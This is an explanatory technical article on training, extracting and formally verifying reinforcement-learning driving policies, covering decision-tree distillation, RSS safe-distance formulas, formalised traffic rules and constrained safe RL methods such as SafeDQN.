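# Training, extracting and verifying reinforcement-learning policies for autonomous driving

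## What the pipeline does and the ideas it rests on

The pipeline produces a driving policy, the part of an automated car that chooses manoeuvres, in three stages. First, a neural network learns to drive in a simulator by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. A second program then copies the network's behaviour into a form people can read, usually a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests ending in an action. Finally, a solver, a program that answers questions of logic and arithmetic, checks whether the tree can cause a collision in a stated mathematical model of traffic.

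Researchers devised the procedure because hand-written rules and learned behaviour, the two usual ways to control a self-driving car, have opposite faults. *Can you trust your autonomous car?* (Schmidt, Kontes and colleagues, 2021) argues that hand-written rules have to be very conservative to be safe, which limits their use on real roads. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) adds that nobody can write rules in advance for every situation. A learned policy, which gives the action to take in each state, can be more efficient and adaptable. However, it consists of a large array of numerical weights that people cannot interpret, and training improves its average result without guaranteeing anything about a particular situation.

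### Behaviour planning

The software of an automated car works as a chain of components. The project page *AI framework for autonomous systems*, from Fraunhofer IIS, the German institute behind the best-known driving example, lists them as perception, route planning, behaviour planning, motion planning and actuators. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, and route planning picks the roads. Behaviour planning chooses manoeuvres such as following, braking or changing lane. Motion planning turns the manoeuvre into a path and a speed profile, which the actuators carry out through steering, throttle and brakes.

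The pipeline normally covers behaviour planning only. In conventional cars this layer is usually a finite-state machine, which has a fixed set of modes, such as car following and lane changing, and defined conditions for switching between them (Aradi, 2020, *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*). Behaviour planning suits reinforcement learning well because it involves choosing among a few distinct options. Hu and colleagues report that, for safety, developers often confine learned methods to choosing manoeuvres and keep more predictable conventional methods underneath. Because the pipeline covers only this layer, a proof about the behaviour planner assumes that the rest of the driving system works correctly, including its measurement of the distance to the car ahead.

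### Reinforcement learning in one car-following situation

Suppose a car follows another in a single lane. The *state* is the information used to choose an action. Here it consists of the gap to the car ahead, the car's own speed, and the closing speed (own speed minus the speed of the car ahead). The *actions* are to brake, to hold speed or to accelerate, and each lasts one second. Braking lowers the speed by 5 m/s, accelerating raises it by 2 m/s, and for simplicity the new speed applies for the whole second. The *reward* is a number that scores each second of driving. Here it is a tenth of the car's speed, so that faster is better, or −100 if the gap reaches zero, which ends the run.

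These ingredients and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Real traffic does not fully fit this description, because other drivers' intentions affect what happens next and no sensor measures them. Aradi therefore treats driving as a partially observable process, although many studies assume for simplicity that the car has all the relevant information.

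One possible policy is: within 15 m, brake if the gap is closing and otherwise hold speed; from 15 m upwards, accelerate until the car reaches 30 m/s. To judge a single action under this policy, reinforcement learning uses the *Q-value*, the total future reward expected after taking that action in that state and following the policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′)

Here r is the immediate reward, P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and V(s′) is the total reward expected from s′ onwards under the policy. The sum runs over all possible next states. For example, suppose a car is driving at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 14 m behind another that keeps a steady 20 m/s. The three actions compare as follows over three seconds.

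| Action now | Gap after one second | Reward for that second | What follows under the policy | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 9 m | 2.5 | brakes once more, then holds: 2.0 + 2.0 | 6.5 |
| Hold speed | 4 m | 3.0 | brakes, but too late: −100 | −97.0 |
| Accelerate | 2 m | 3.2 | brakes, but too late: −100 | −96.8 |

Braking earns the least reward in the first second but is the only sensible choice. In this toy case, the sums are easy to calculate by hand. With continuous states, more vehicles and uncertain behaviour, they are impossible to tabulate, so a neural network estimates them. In the deep Q-network, the original design of this kind, the network outputs one Q-value for each action, and the car takes the action with the highest value.

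### The same policy as a decision tree

A decision tree policy is a policy written as a sequence of threshold tests on state features that ends in an action. The car-following policy above becomes a tree with four end points, or leaves:

```
gap below 15 m?
├─ yes: closing speed above 0?
│       ├─ yes → brake
│       └─ no  → hold speed
└─ no:  own speed below 30 m/s?
        ├─ yes → accelerate
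        └─ no  → hold speed
```

Each test in the decision tree compares one feature with one number, so the tree divides the state space into box-shaped regions and assigns one action to each. A person can follow the path to any decision, and a solver can treat each region as a separate, simple case.

### Test scores, readability and proof

People may claim that such a tree scored well in tests, that a person can read it, or that it is provably safe in a model, but none of these claims implies another.

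The tree provably never causes a collision if, in every test run, the car starts at least 15 m behind the car ahead, at no more than 30 m/s, and the car ahead drives steadily at 22 m/s or faster. The car's own speed stays below 32 m/s, so the gap shrinks by less than 10 m in any second, and more than 5 m remain when it first drops below 15 m. The tree then brakes, so the gap shrinks by less than 5 m in the next second. If the gap is still closing after that, one more second of braking ends the approach.

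If the car ahead drives at 15 m/s and the follower is 20 m behind at 30 m/s, the tree holds speed, because the gap is not below 15 m and the speed is not below 30 m/s. One second later the gap is 5 m, and braking can no longer prevent a collision. Braking at once would have prevented it with 5 m to spare. The earlier proof is still correct, but it covers only the traffic it assumes. Although the tree is very readable, a reader could easily have missed that its lower branch does not account for closing speed.

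The same kind of failure appears in published experiments. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained a tree of 31 nodes (tests and leaves together) for a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle must keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. The tree's average score over 50 runs was perfect. But they used a solver to find a starting position from which the tree loses, because when the ball is near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillates and can miss it.

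*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) measured how rare such failures can be in cart-pole, a standard simulated task in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright. It tested six tree policies with near-maximal scores. The verifier could not prove any of them safe for 200 time steps, and for one it stopped at step 27. A policy without a proof may still be safe, because the verifier works with sets of states slightly larger than the true ones. But two of the six also failed in actual runs, and for one of these only 12 of 100 million sampled start states led to failure. A test of 1,000 runs would have about one chance in 8,000 of including such a start. The reward in cart-pole counts exactly the steps survived, so it was not at fault, but averaging it over many good runs hides a few bad ones.

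A policy can also be hard to read even when it is a tree. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes trees for a two-lane highway task that represent a shield, a component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions while the system runs. The tree had size 7 when the car's speed was fixed and size 113 when the car could change speed. Solvers can handle much larger trees than people can read. Bastani and colleagues checked a 769-node tree for the original Pong in seconds, though they checked only whether small changes to a given state would alter the action.

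A proof covers only one policy, one environment model (the equations and assumptions about vehicles and other drivers) and often a limited number of time steps. Bastani and colleagues proved that a decision tree for the cart-pole task was safe for ten steps under a linear approximation of the physics. All six trees that König and colleagues examined also passed a ten-step check, including the two known to fail at later steps.

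### The three stages

Training starts from a simulator and a reward. A neural network drives through a very large number of simulated situations, and a learning algorithm adjusts its weights so that actions with good consequences become more likely. Designers can build safety into this stage, for instance by requiring a minimum distance to other vehicles. The result is the *oracle*, the trained policy that the next stage copies. That stage receives the oracle's action for any state and, where possible, the Q-values, which measure how much worse a different action would be.

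Extraction, also called distillation, means training a readable policy to imitate the oracle. A program collects states from simulated driving, labels each with the oracle's action, and fits a decision tree to these examples. In the table above, the wrong action loses more than 100 points, but on an empty road it may lose almost nothing. VIPER, the algorithm Bastani and colleagues introduced, therefore uses the Q-values to concentrate on the states where a mistake loses the most. This stage produces a tree that drives well in simulation but has no guarantee.

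Verification needs the tree, an environment model and a *specification*, which states precisely which states are unsafe and from which starting states safety must hold. Engineers write all three as logical formulas. The tree is easy to convert because each path from top to leaf is already a list of inequalities. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula with arithmetic can be made true, searches for a run that starts in a permitted state, follows the tree and the model, and ends in a collision. If no such run exists, the policy is safe within the model. If one exists, the solver returns it as a *counterexample*, such as a run from the start above, with a 20 m gap and a slow car ahead. Engineers can then repair the tree or train again, after which they must repeat the verification.

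### Why the proof concerns the tree and not the network

In principle, a solver could verify the oracle directly, which would make extraction unnecessary, but this is computationally hard. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) explains that even deciding whether a network can give an unsafe action somewhere in a small region of states is NP-hard, and in the worst case the effort grows exponentially with the size of the network. Verifying collision avoidance requires reasoning beyond a single decision to a whole sequence, in which each action changes the next state. The survey identifies the computation needed for this as the dominant bottleneck.

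Bastani and colleagues compared tree and neural-network policies on Pong. For five game states, they computed how far the state could shift before the action changed. The tree took just under 2.9 seconds per state. Reluplex, then a leading verifier for neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and gave no answer on the fifth within an hour. The network was a separately trained policy, and Marzari and colleagues report that newer tools handle single-decision questions much better than exact solvers like Reluplex, so the advantage measured in 2018 may not hold today. Verifying trees can also be difficult over long runs. The verifier of König and colleagues often ran out of memory on cart-pole before it reached 200 steps.

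A proof about the tree does not carry over to the network, because the two may act differently in some states. In the simplified Pong game, the original network did not fail from the starting state where the tree failed, but Bastani and colleagues note that they had no way of knowing whether it failed from others. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) verified trees copied from networks, though the networks remained the policies of interest. They then simulated the networks and found that the verified properties carried over with a deviation of less than 0.6 percentage points. This is useful evidence about the networks, but such tests can miss rare failures. For the guarantee to apply to the car, the car has to run the extracted tree instead of the network.

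Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published this procedure as VIPER in 2018. They named self-driving cars among their motivations but tested it on games and standard control tasks. In 2021, Schmidt, Kontes and colleagues at Fraunhofer IIS applied it to driving with SafeVIPER, which adds safety measures to both training and extraction. The SafeVIPER policy has to overtake several vehicles on a highway, and the proof of its safety applies to a linearised model of how the vehicles move.

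## Stating what safe driving means and modelling the traffic

Although the proof comes last in the pipeline, engineers should write down what it must show before they train anything. They can then use the same definition of safety to design the reward and, later, to state the property that the solver checks. If the reward and the specification differ, even a policy that maximises its reward can fail verification. For example, suppose the reward penalises only collisions, while the specification requires a minimum gap to the car ahead. Driving very close then incurs no penalty in training and allows higher speeds, so the network may well learn to do it. The extracted tree will reproduce this behaviour, and the solver will find violations that more training with the same reward will not remove.

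Writing a specification and an environment model involves six choices. The table lists the ones made for the car-following proof in the previous section and what each leaves out.

| Choice | In the car-following proof | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| State features | gap, own speed, closing speed | traffic behind the car and in other lanes |
| Actions | brake, hold speed, accelerate | steering, and weaker brakes on a wet road |
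| Time step | one second | events just after a decision, to which the car cannot respond for almost a second |
| Start states | gap of at least 15 m, own speed of at most 30 m/s | a car that cuts in closer than 15 m |
| Unsafe states | gap of zero or less | near misses and collisions from behind |
| Other drivers | the car ahead keeps a steady speed of at least 22 m/s | any braking by the car ahead |

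### The safe distance, term by term

A rule that forbids only collisions gives little guidance while driving, because a collision may become unavoidable long before it happens. Many specifications therefore also require a safe distance. The best-known definition comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) defines a gap as safe if the car behind can avoid a collision in the following worst case. The car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The car behind, usually called the ego car when it is automated, takes some time to react and may accelerate during that time. It then brakes, perhaps only gently, until it stops.

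Let v be the ego car's speed, u the speed of the car ahead and ρ the reaction time. The ego car accelerates by at most a and later brakes by at least b, while the car ahead brakes by at most B. Four distances make up the formula:

- At its present speed, the ego car covers v·ρ during the reaction time.
- If it accelerates throughout that time, it covers an extra ½·a·ρ².
- Its speed is now v + ρ·a. A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed w needs w²/(2b) to stop, so the ego car needs a further (v + ρ·a)²/(2b).
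- The car ahead also moves forward while it brakes, by u²/(2B). This gives the ego car more room, so the formula subtracts it.

The safe distance is therefore

d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + ρ·a)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s, the reaction time is 0.5 s, the ego car accelerates by at most 2 m/s² and brakes by at least 4 m/s², and the car ahead brakes by at most 8 m/s². The four terms are 15, 0.25, 120.1 and 56.25 m, so the safe distance is about 79 m, or 2.6 seconds of driving. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results.

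| Assumption changed | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 79 m |
| Reaction time of 1 s instead of 0.5 s | 103 m |
| Ego car brakes by at least 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 39 m |
| Car ahead brakes by up to 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 90 m |
| Car ahead can stop instantly | 135 m |

The ego car's own braking has the largest effect, and it depends on tyres, load and weather. The ego car cannot measure the braking limit of the car ahead. Assuming a high limit covers more real situations but makes driving more defensive. In the extreme case in the last row, the ego car has to treat every moving car as if it were stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that this does not allow traffic to flow normally. They argue that regulators should set these values, since the values determine what one driver may assume about another.

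RSS supplements the formula with a "proper response", which specifies what the ego car must do when the gap becomes unsafe. The car has the reaction time to respond, must then brake by at least b until the gap is safe again, and must not start moving if it has already stopped. At a safe distance, it may drive as it likes within its limits. An inductive proof shows that such a car never hits the one ahead. From any safe situation, a proper response leads without a collision to either another safe situation or a standstill. This structure is useful for verification because a solver can check that one step preserves safety without following a whole journey.

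### Machine-checked versions

The RSS formula compares only the places where the two cars stop. This is enough when the ego car brakes more weakly than the car ahead, because once their speeds are equal the gap can only shrink, so it is smallest when both have stopped. If the ego car brakes harder, it may hit the car ahead before either has stopped. For example, suppose the ego car drives at 30 m/s, 22 m behind a car at 20 m/s. The car ahead brakes at 4 m/s², and the ego car reacts after half a second and brakes at 8 m/s². According to the formula, the ego car stops 0.75 m behind the car ahead, but the two collide after about 2.6 seconds.

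*Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, by Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, also covers this case. Isabelle is a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The paper extends an earlier Isabelle theory of the safe-distance rule in the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty. The current version of that theory, *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* (Rizaldi and Immler, 2026), treats the front of the ego car and the rear of the other car as points. It assumes that both cars brake at constant rates and never reverse. If the ego car can stop before the point where the other car began to brake, no collision is possible. If it would stop at or beyond the other car's final position, a collision is certain. In all other cases, the checker has to work out whether the two cars' curves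 of position over time meet.

With a reaction time added, Rizaldi and colleagues had to distinguish five cases. While writing the proof, they found that they also had to consider whether the car ahead stops before the ego car reacts, which is easy to overlook in a proof on paper. The resulting checker is sound and complete, meaning it accepts a gap exactly when no collision can occur in the model. In the example above, it requires a gap of 23.5 m.

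Strauss and Mitsch (2023) verified RSS itself in *Slow Down, Move Over*, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X. It handles continuous motion as well as separate control decisions, so a collision between two time steps cannot go unnoticed. They proved that the proper response prevents collisions between cars driving in the same direction and between cars approaching each other in one lane. The proof rests on an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains every start state and no unsafe state, and that the cars never leave. Here it consists of the states in which the ego car, braking at its minimum rate, would stop behind the point where the car ahead would stop if it braked at its maximum rate. They also proved that the RSS distance is the smallest safe distance, since the worst case ends in a collision if the cars start any closer.

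These proofs show that the algebra is correct, but not that the model matches the physics of driving. Strauss and Mitsch leave out tyre friction, because including it would leave the equations of motion without an exact solution, and they leave sideways movement to future research. Both projects also prove their results for exact real numbers, whereas the programs they ran use rounded ones.

### From an overtaking rule to a formula

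People expect a car to obey traffic law as well as avoid collisions. Rizaldi and colleagues divide the work of making a law precise into two tasks. The first is to write the law's structure in logic, leaving terms such as "safe distance" undefined. The second, which is much harder, is to define those terms using positions and speeds.

They worked with section 5(4) of the StVO, the German road traffic regulations, which covers overtaking. When changing to the left lane, a driver must not endanger anyone following in it. The driver must return to the right lane as soon as possible and must not obstruct the driver being overtaken. They wrote these duties in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about time, in which G means "at all times":

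1. G (beginning to overtake → safe distance to the car behind)
2. G (merging back ↔ safe to return)
3. G (finishing the manoeuvre → safe distance to the car behind)

The single arrow means "only if" and the double arrow means "exactly when". The manoeuvre begins when the car first touches the lane divider and ends when it is fully back in its original lane.

Choosing these conditions required legal research. German courts and commentaries allow an overtaking driver to make a following car slow down if it can do so safely. Rizaldi and colleagues therefore interpreted "endangered" as the lack of a safe distance. They interpreted "obstructed" the same way, although their legal analysis also mentions that a returning driver must not force others to brake. A safe distance does not guarantee this, because the car behind may still have to slow down a little.

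"As soon as possible" was harder to formalise. In one simulated manoeuvre, the ego car overtook a slower car in about eight seconds. This satisfied the first and third formulas but broke the second, because the car did not merge at the moment it became safe. Replacing the double arrow with a single one made the manoeuvre satisfy the second formula too. However, the weaker formula also accepts a car that stays in the left lane forever, which the law clearly forbids.

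A logic with explicit time limits would allow something in between, such as merging within three seconds of the first safe moment, but someone would still have to choose the three seconds. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes TR2MTL, a framework in which language models turn traffic rules into formulas with time limits. This can save work, but someone still has to choose any number that the law omits. The law also gives no fixed value for the safe distance, which depends on speed and road surface. Rizaldi and colleagues assumed that every car in their example had a reaction time of one second and maximum braking of 8 m/s², which would be wrong for many lorries.

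Rules can also conflict. For example, a car may have to leave its lane to avoid hitting a pedestrian, so a specification that treats both rules as absolute may be impossible to satisfy. In *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023) found only a few studies that deal with competing rules, for instance by ranking them.

### What other drivers may do

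The environment model has to limit the behaviour of other drivers, because no car can protect itself against everything others could do. The common choices are to assume constant speed, a car-following model or worst-case braking.

Constant speed is the strongest assumption and gives the simplest proofs, but the results can be absurd. If the car ahead is certain to stay at 30 m/s, the ego car from the RSS example is provably safe at a gap of 38 cm, because it closes the gap by 25 cm while accelerating for half a second and by another 12.5 cm while braking back to 30 m/s. Mehdipour and colleagues note that proofs with this assumption do not necessarily establish safety in mixed traffic, where people drive some of the vehicles.

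A car-following model is an equation that gives a driver's acceleration from the gap and the speeds. It is more realistic because the simulated driver slows down when the traffic ahead does. But it describes how people typically drive, so a proof based on it covers only drivers who follow the equation, not someone who looks at a phone or brakes hard for an animal. The equations are also usually nonlinear, so they are harder for a solver to handle, and the model still needs a separate assumption about the first car in the queue.

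The worst-case braking assumption allows the car ahead to do anything within stated limits. It is the weakest of the three assumptions, so a proof based on it applies to the most situations. Verification is often manageable in a single lane. Harder braking by the car ahead can only make the gap smaller, so it is enough to check the hardest braking. With several lanes, the worst case is less obvious, because a car that brakes may endanger those behind it, while a car that accelerates may close a gap that the ego car needs. According to Mehdipour and colleagues, researchers simplify lane changes by treating forward and sideways motion separately, which adds some unnecessary caution. For unrestricted traffic, most methods check the possible movements of others while the car is driving instead of attempting a proof in advance.

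Assuming worst-case braking means the ego car must keep a long following distance. Other drivers may move into a gap of 79 m, and the ego car then has to fall back again. Engineers therefore have to choose limits that real drivers rarely exceed but that still allow normal driving, and check on the road whether the limits hold.

### Learning the rules from human driving

Because good rules are so hard to write, some researchers try to learn them from data. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) starts from recordings of experts, which contain only acceptable behaviour. An ordinary decision tree needs examples of at least two classes, such as safe and unsafe, so the paper uses a one-class tree, which draws boxes around the recorded data and treats everything outside them as a violation. At each step, the training algorithm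 estimates how densely the data lie along every feature, finds the intervals in which they cluster, and splits on the feature that best separates the clusters.

The program then converts the tree into a logical formula and trains a new policy that receives a penalty of 1 whenever it breaks the formula. During training, the program counts how often the policy breaks each rule and removes those the policy almost never breaks. The reasoning is that a rule is probably real if a policy would benefit from breaking it but the experts never did.

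Baert and colleagues tested this method on highD, a dataset of vehicle movements recorded on German motorways. In simulations based on up to 3,000 recorded scenarios, their policy left the road less often and had fewer collisions than one trained without constraints. It also did better than one trained with hand-designed penalties for both events.

However, a person still has to review the learned rules. One rule treats any speed below 20.67 m/s (74 km/h) as a violation, so a car that stops for a traffic jam breaks it. Another sets a general minimum distance of 18.83 m to the nearest cars in the same lane. With the braking values used above, RSS would require about 43 m even if both cars drove at the lowest speed the learned rules permit. The method learned how close people drive rather than how close it is safe to drive. A further rule pushes the car towards the left lane, although German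 law requires drivers to keep right. The researchers themselves call this rule debatable.

Baert and colleagues describe the problem as ill-posed because many different sets of rules fit the same recordings. Deeper trees produce tighter boxes and may forbid harmless behaviour that the recordings do not contain. The rules also depend on the task. In a test with simple simulated robots, rules learned from pushing a box reduced the safety cost of a different task, driving to a goal, from 27.9 to 4.5. But they also reduced the reward from 13.9 to 0.5, so the robot was safer mainly because it accomplished almost none of the task. Finally, the theoretical argument for safety assumes that the learned region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside. A union of boxes is often not convex (an L-shape, for example), so the argument does not hold in general.

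The learned formula is therefore best seen as a draft. A person still has to choose the features, decide whose driving counts as a good example, and add hazards missing from the recordings. Recordings of normal traffic contain few near-crashes, which matter most for safety.

### Impossible starts, missing hazards and cars that never move

A precise specification can still be wrong. One common mistake is to include inevitable collision states, from which no action is safe, among the start states. Suppose the toy model from the previous section now allows the car ahead to slow by 8 m/s each second. Both cars start at 22 m/s with a gap of 15 m, which the old specification permits. The car controlled by the tree accelerates and crashes within two seconds. Even if it braked from the start, the gap would shrink to 12 m, then 6 m, and the cars would collide in the third second. The solver would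 correctly report a counterexample, but training could not remove it.

The usual solution is to start the proof only from states that are already safe. Strauss and Mitsch, for example, require the RSS distance at the start. This can exclude real situations, such as another driver cutting in at 15 m, along with impossible ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that some of these situations are part of everyday driving. A car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot ensure that none of them will hit it, and forbidding such situations "amounts to staying in the parking lot". RSS therefore aims to ensure only that the ego car never causes a collision, so a proof of RSS compliance is weaker than a proof that no collision occurs.

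Hazards missing from the model are harder to notice, because the solver cannot return a counterexample that involves them. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a car ahead that changes lane and reveals a stationary obstacle. At 30 m/s, an ego car that keeps the 79 m gap from the RSS example may then need up to 135 m to stop. To cover this case, the car has to detect vehicles further ahead or assume that there may be an obstacle in the area it cannot see.

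A specification can also be too easy to satisfy. A tree with a single leaf that always brakes passes the original car-following proof, since it never hits a car ahead that drives steadily at 22 m/s or faster. It also stops its own car on the motorway, but nothing hits that car because the model has no traffic behind it. Formally, a safety specification requires only that something bad never happens, and all the verification studies that Mehdipour and colleagues reviewed use specifications of this kind.

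To rule out such a policy, engineers can also require that something good eventually happens, such as the car reaching its destination within ten minutes. But even a perfect driver would fail this requirement in a traffic jam, so it needs a condition. For example, engineers can require the car to reach a certain speed within a set time if the lane ahead stays clear. They then have to define "clear" as carefully as they defined the safe distance.

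## Training the neural driving policy

A learning algorithm cannot use the specification directly, because it needs a number for every step of driving. Engineers usually express safety numerically in one of two ways. They can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the car collides, or count collisions separately and limit the expected number. The second approach turns the task into a constrained Markov decision process.

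### A penalty for collisions

With a penalty, the algorithm maximises r − λc, where r is the ordinary reward, c is the cost of the step (for example, 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise), and λ is a weight the engineers choose. Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can use this formula unchanged, but a good λ is hard to choose.

The car-following reward in the first section pays a tenth of the car's speed every second, or 100 points per kilometre, and deducts 100 points for a collision. A car that crashes after one kilometre scores the same as one that stays parked, and a car that crashes after two kilometres scores higher. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives a rate of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km for the United States. At that rate, the collision penalty would have to be 80 million points for driving to score the same as staying parked.

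Published rewards have the same flaw. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines nine of them, including one from a racing game. Seven give a higher score to a trip that ends in a crash halfway than to a car that stays parked. Even under the strictest of the nine, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 to 17 would score higher by driving than by staying parked, by the researchers' rough estimate.

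Setting the penalty for crashes too high can keep the car from learning to drive. Early in training the car crashes often, so with a huge penalty its best option is to stand still, and it gains no driving experience. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually.

Penalizing only collisions does not discourage close driving, as the previous section showed and *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) therefore adds penalties based on the RSS distances, so the car loses reward before a crash.

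### A limit on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process keeps reward and cost apart:

maximise J_R(π) = E[Σ γᵗ·r_t] subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ·c_t] ≤ d

E is the average over all runs the policy π can produce, and γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1, that makes later steps count less. If a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the run, J_C is roughly the share of runs that end in a collision. A limit d of 0.001 then allows about one crash in 1,000 runs. Engineers can justify this limit more easily than a penalty of 100 points or 80 million points.

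The usual way to solve the problem is to combine both quantities in one formula, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ·(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The weight λ, or multiplier, plays the same role as the fixed penalty, but the algorithm now adjusts it during training. It alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and updating λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + α·(J_C − d))

The step size α sets how fast λ changes. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) introduced RCPO, a widely used version that updates λ more slowly than the policy so that the policy has time to adjust.

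Suppose λ is 88, α is 100 and d is 0.001, and 21 of the last 1,000 runs ended in a crash. The new value of λ is 88 + 100·(0.021 − 0.001) = 90. This small change reverses the decision in the following situation.

| Action | Expected reward | Expected cost | Score at λ = 88 | Score at λ = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 60 | 0.10 | 51.20 | 51.00 |
| Brake | 52 | 0.01 | 51.12 | 51.10 |

If the crashes now stop, each update lowers the multiplier λ by 0.1. After 12 updates λ is 88.8, so the car accelerates again and the crashes may return. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a common problem. The multiplier lags behind the policy, so training swings between too little caution and too much.

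The method is still in use. *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) applies it to overtaking on highways. According to Fraunhofer IIS, SafeVIPER uses a constrained process to make the car keep a safe distance.

### SafeDQN

SafeDQN applies the Lagrangian method to the deep Q-network. Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues (2022), in *How to Learn from Risk*, designed it to solve a practical problem. A deep Q-network stores past steps and learns from them many times. If the stored rewards already include the penalty, they become outdated whenever λ changes. SafeDQN therefore uses two networks:

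1. The car drives in a simulator, and the program stores the state, action, reward, cost and next state of every step.
2. The first network learns the benefit of each action, Q(s, a). Its target is r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), the reward now plus the best benefit available in the next state.
3. The second network learns the risk, Q_C(s, a). Its target is c + γ·min Q_C(s′, a′), the cost now plus the lowest risk available in the next state.
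4. The car takes the action with the highest Q − λ·Q_C. (The paper prints a plus sign here, but since costs are positive, only a minus sign penalises risk.)
5. Every 2,000 steps, the program updates λ using the crash rate in recent runs.

The benefit network's target is computed as if the car will go on to collect as much reward as possible, and the risk network's target as if it will drive as carefully as possible. The car actually follows a compromise between the two, so its real risk can be higher than the risk network's estimate.

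Although λ is called a "learned factor", its starting value also matters because training may change it only modestly. Schmidt and colleagues started λ at 100, with a step size of 1 and a limit of 0.001. They trained for two million steps, which allows 1,000 updates. Over that many updates, a constant crash rate of 3% would raise λ only to 129, and training without crashes would lower it to 99.

Tests of SafeDQN covered six scenarios in the traffic simulator SUMO. Three were in town (a left turn, a right turn and a roundabout) and three on a highway (driving along it, merging onto it and following the route where the highway splits). The car could change lane, choose one of five target speeds up to 14 m/s (50 km/h), or carry on as before. It earned points for speed and 100 points for reaching its goal, and lost 100 for a crash or a wrong turn.

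Two of the algorithms compared, an ordinary deep Q-network (DQN) and PPO, accounted for crashes only through this penalty. PPO adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. The third algorithm, RCPO+, is a constrained version of PPO. Each cell shows the average return (total reward per run) and the crash rate.

| Scenario | DQN | PPO | RCPO+ | SafeDQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 78, 0% | 141, 8% | 149, 4% | 150, 0% |
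| Right turn | 74, 30% | 111, 10% | 71, 4% | 156, 0% |
| Roundabout | 42, 4% | 118, 18% | 66, 6% | 44, 0% |
| Highway, driving | 14, 20% | 144, 20% | 153, 16% | 107, 18% |
| Highway, merging | 4, 0% | 45, 2% | 21, 0% | 5, 0% |
| Highway, split | 40, 0% | 148, 6% | 66, 0% | 132, 0% |

SafeDQN's lack of crashes in five of the six scenarios is weaker evidence than it looks. Each test had 100 runs, and a policy that crashes 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without a crash. Confirming the limit of one crash in 1,000 runs would take about 3,000 runs without a crash. For every algorithm, the researchers also picked the best policy from each training run using the same tests that they report. They gave RCPO+ a limit of one crash in 100 runs, ten times looser than SafeDQN's, but this can explain only part of the difference because RCPO+ exceeded even that limit in four scenarios.

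With separate networks, researchers can check the risk estimates on their own. The risk network flagged 81% to 96% of the actions that led directly to a collision, depending on the scenario. When the car was driving along the highway, however, only 21% of the actions the network flagged were immediately followed by a collision. Schmidt and colleagues also found that small changes in the input could considerably alter both the risk and the benefit estimates.

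### Safe on average

A penalty and a cost limit both control an average over many runs. Suppose a policy crashes whenever the car ahead swerves to reveal a stationary lorry, which happens in one run out of 2,000. The policy meets a limit of one crash in 1,000 runs, although it fails every time in that situation. A solver would reject the policy, because the specification covers every permitted start state. A lower limit may not help, since the algorithm estimates the crash rate from sampled runs, which may never include the lorry.

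A single multiplier also gives the cost the same weight in every state. According to Zhang and colleagues, this tends to make a policy too cautious in safe states and still unsafe in dangerous ones. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a stricter problem in which the cost must stay within its limit at every step. One approach replaces λ with a network that gives each state its own multiplier.

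Such networks make the swings in training worse, because an update for one state also changes the output for similar states. Zhang and colleagues reduced the swings by adding a penalty that grows with the square of the violation, and proved that the multipliers converge under standard assumptions. But the method relies on neural networks to estimate the future cost in each state, and the estimates can be wrong in states that are rare in training. Some other methods block unsafe actions during training, which requires a reliable way to recognise them.

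### Reinforcement learning for driving in 2025 and 2026

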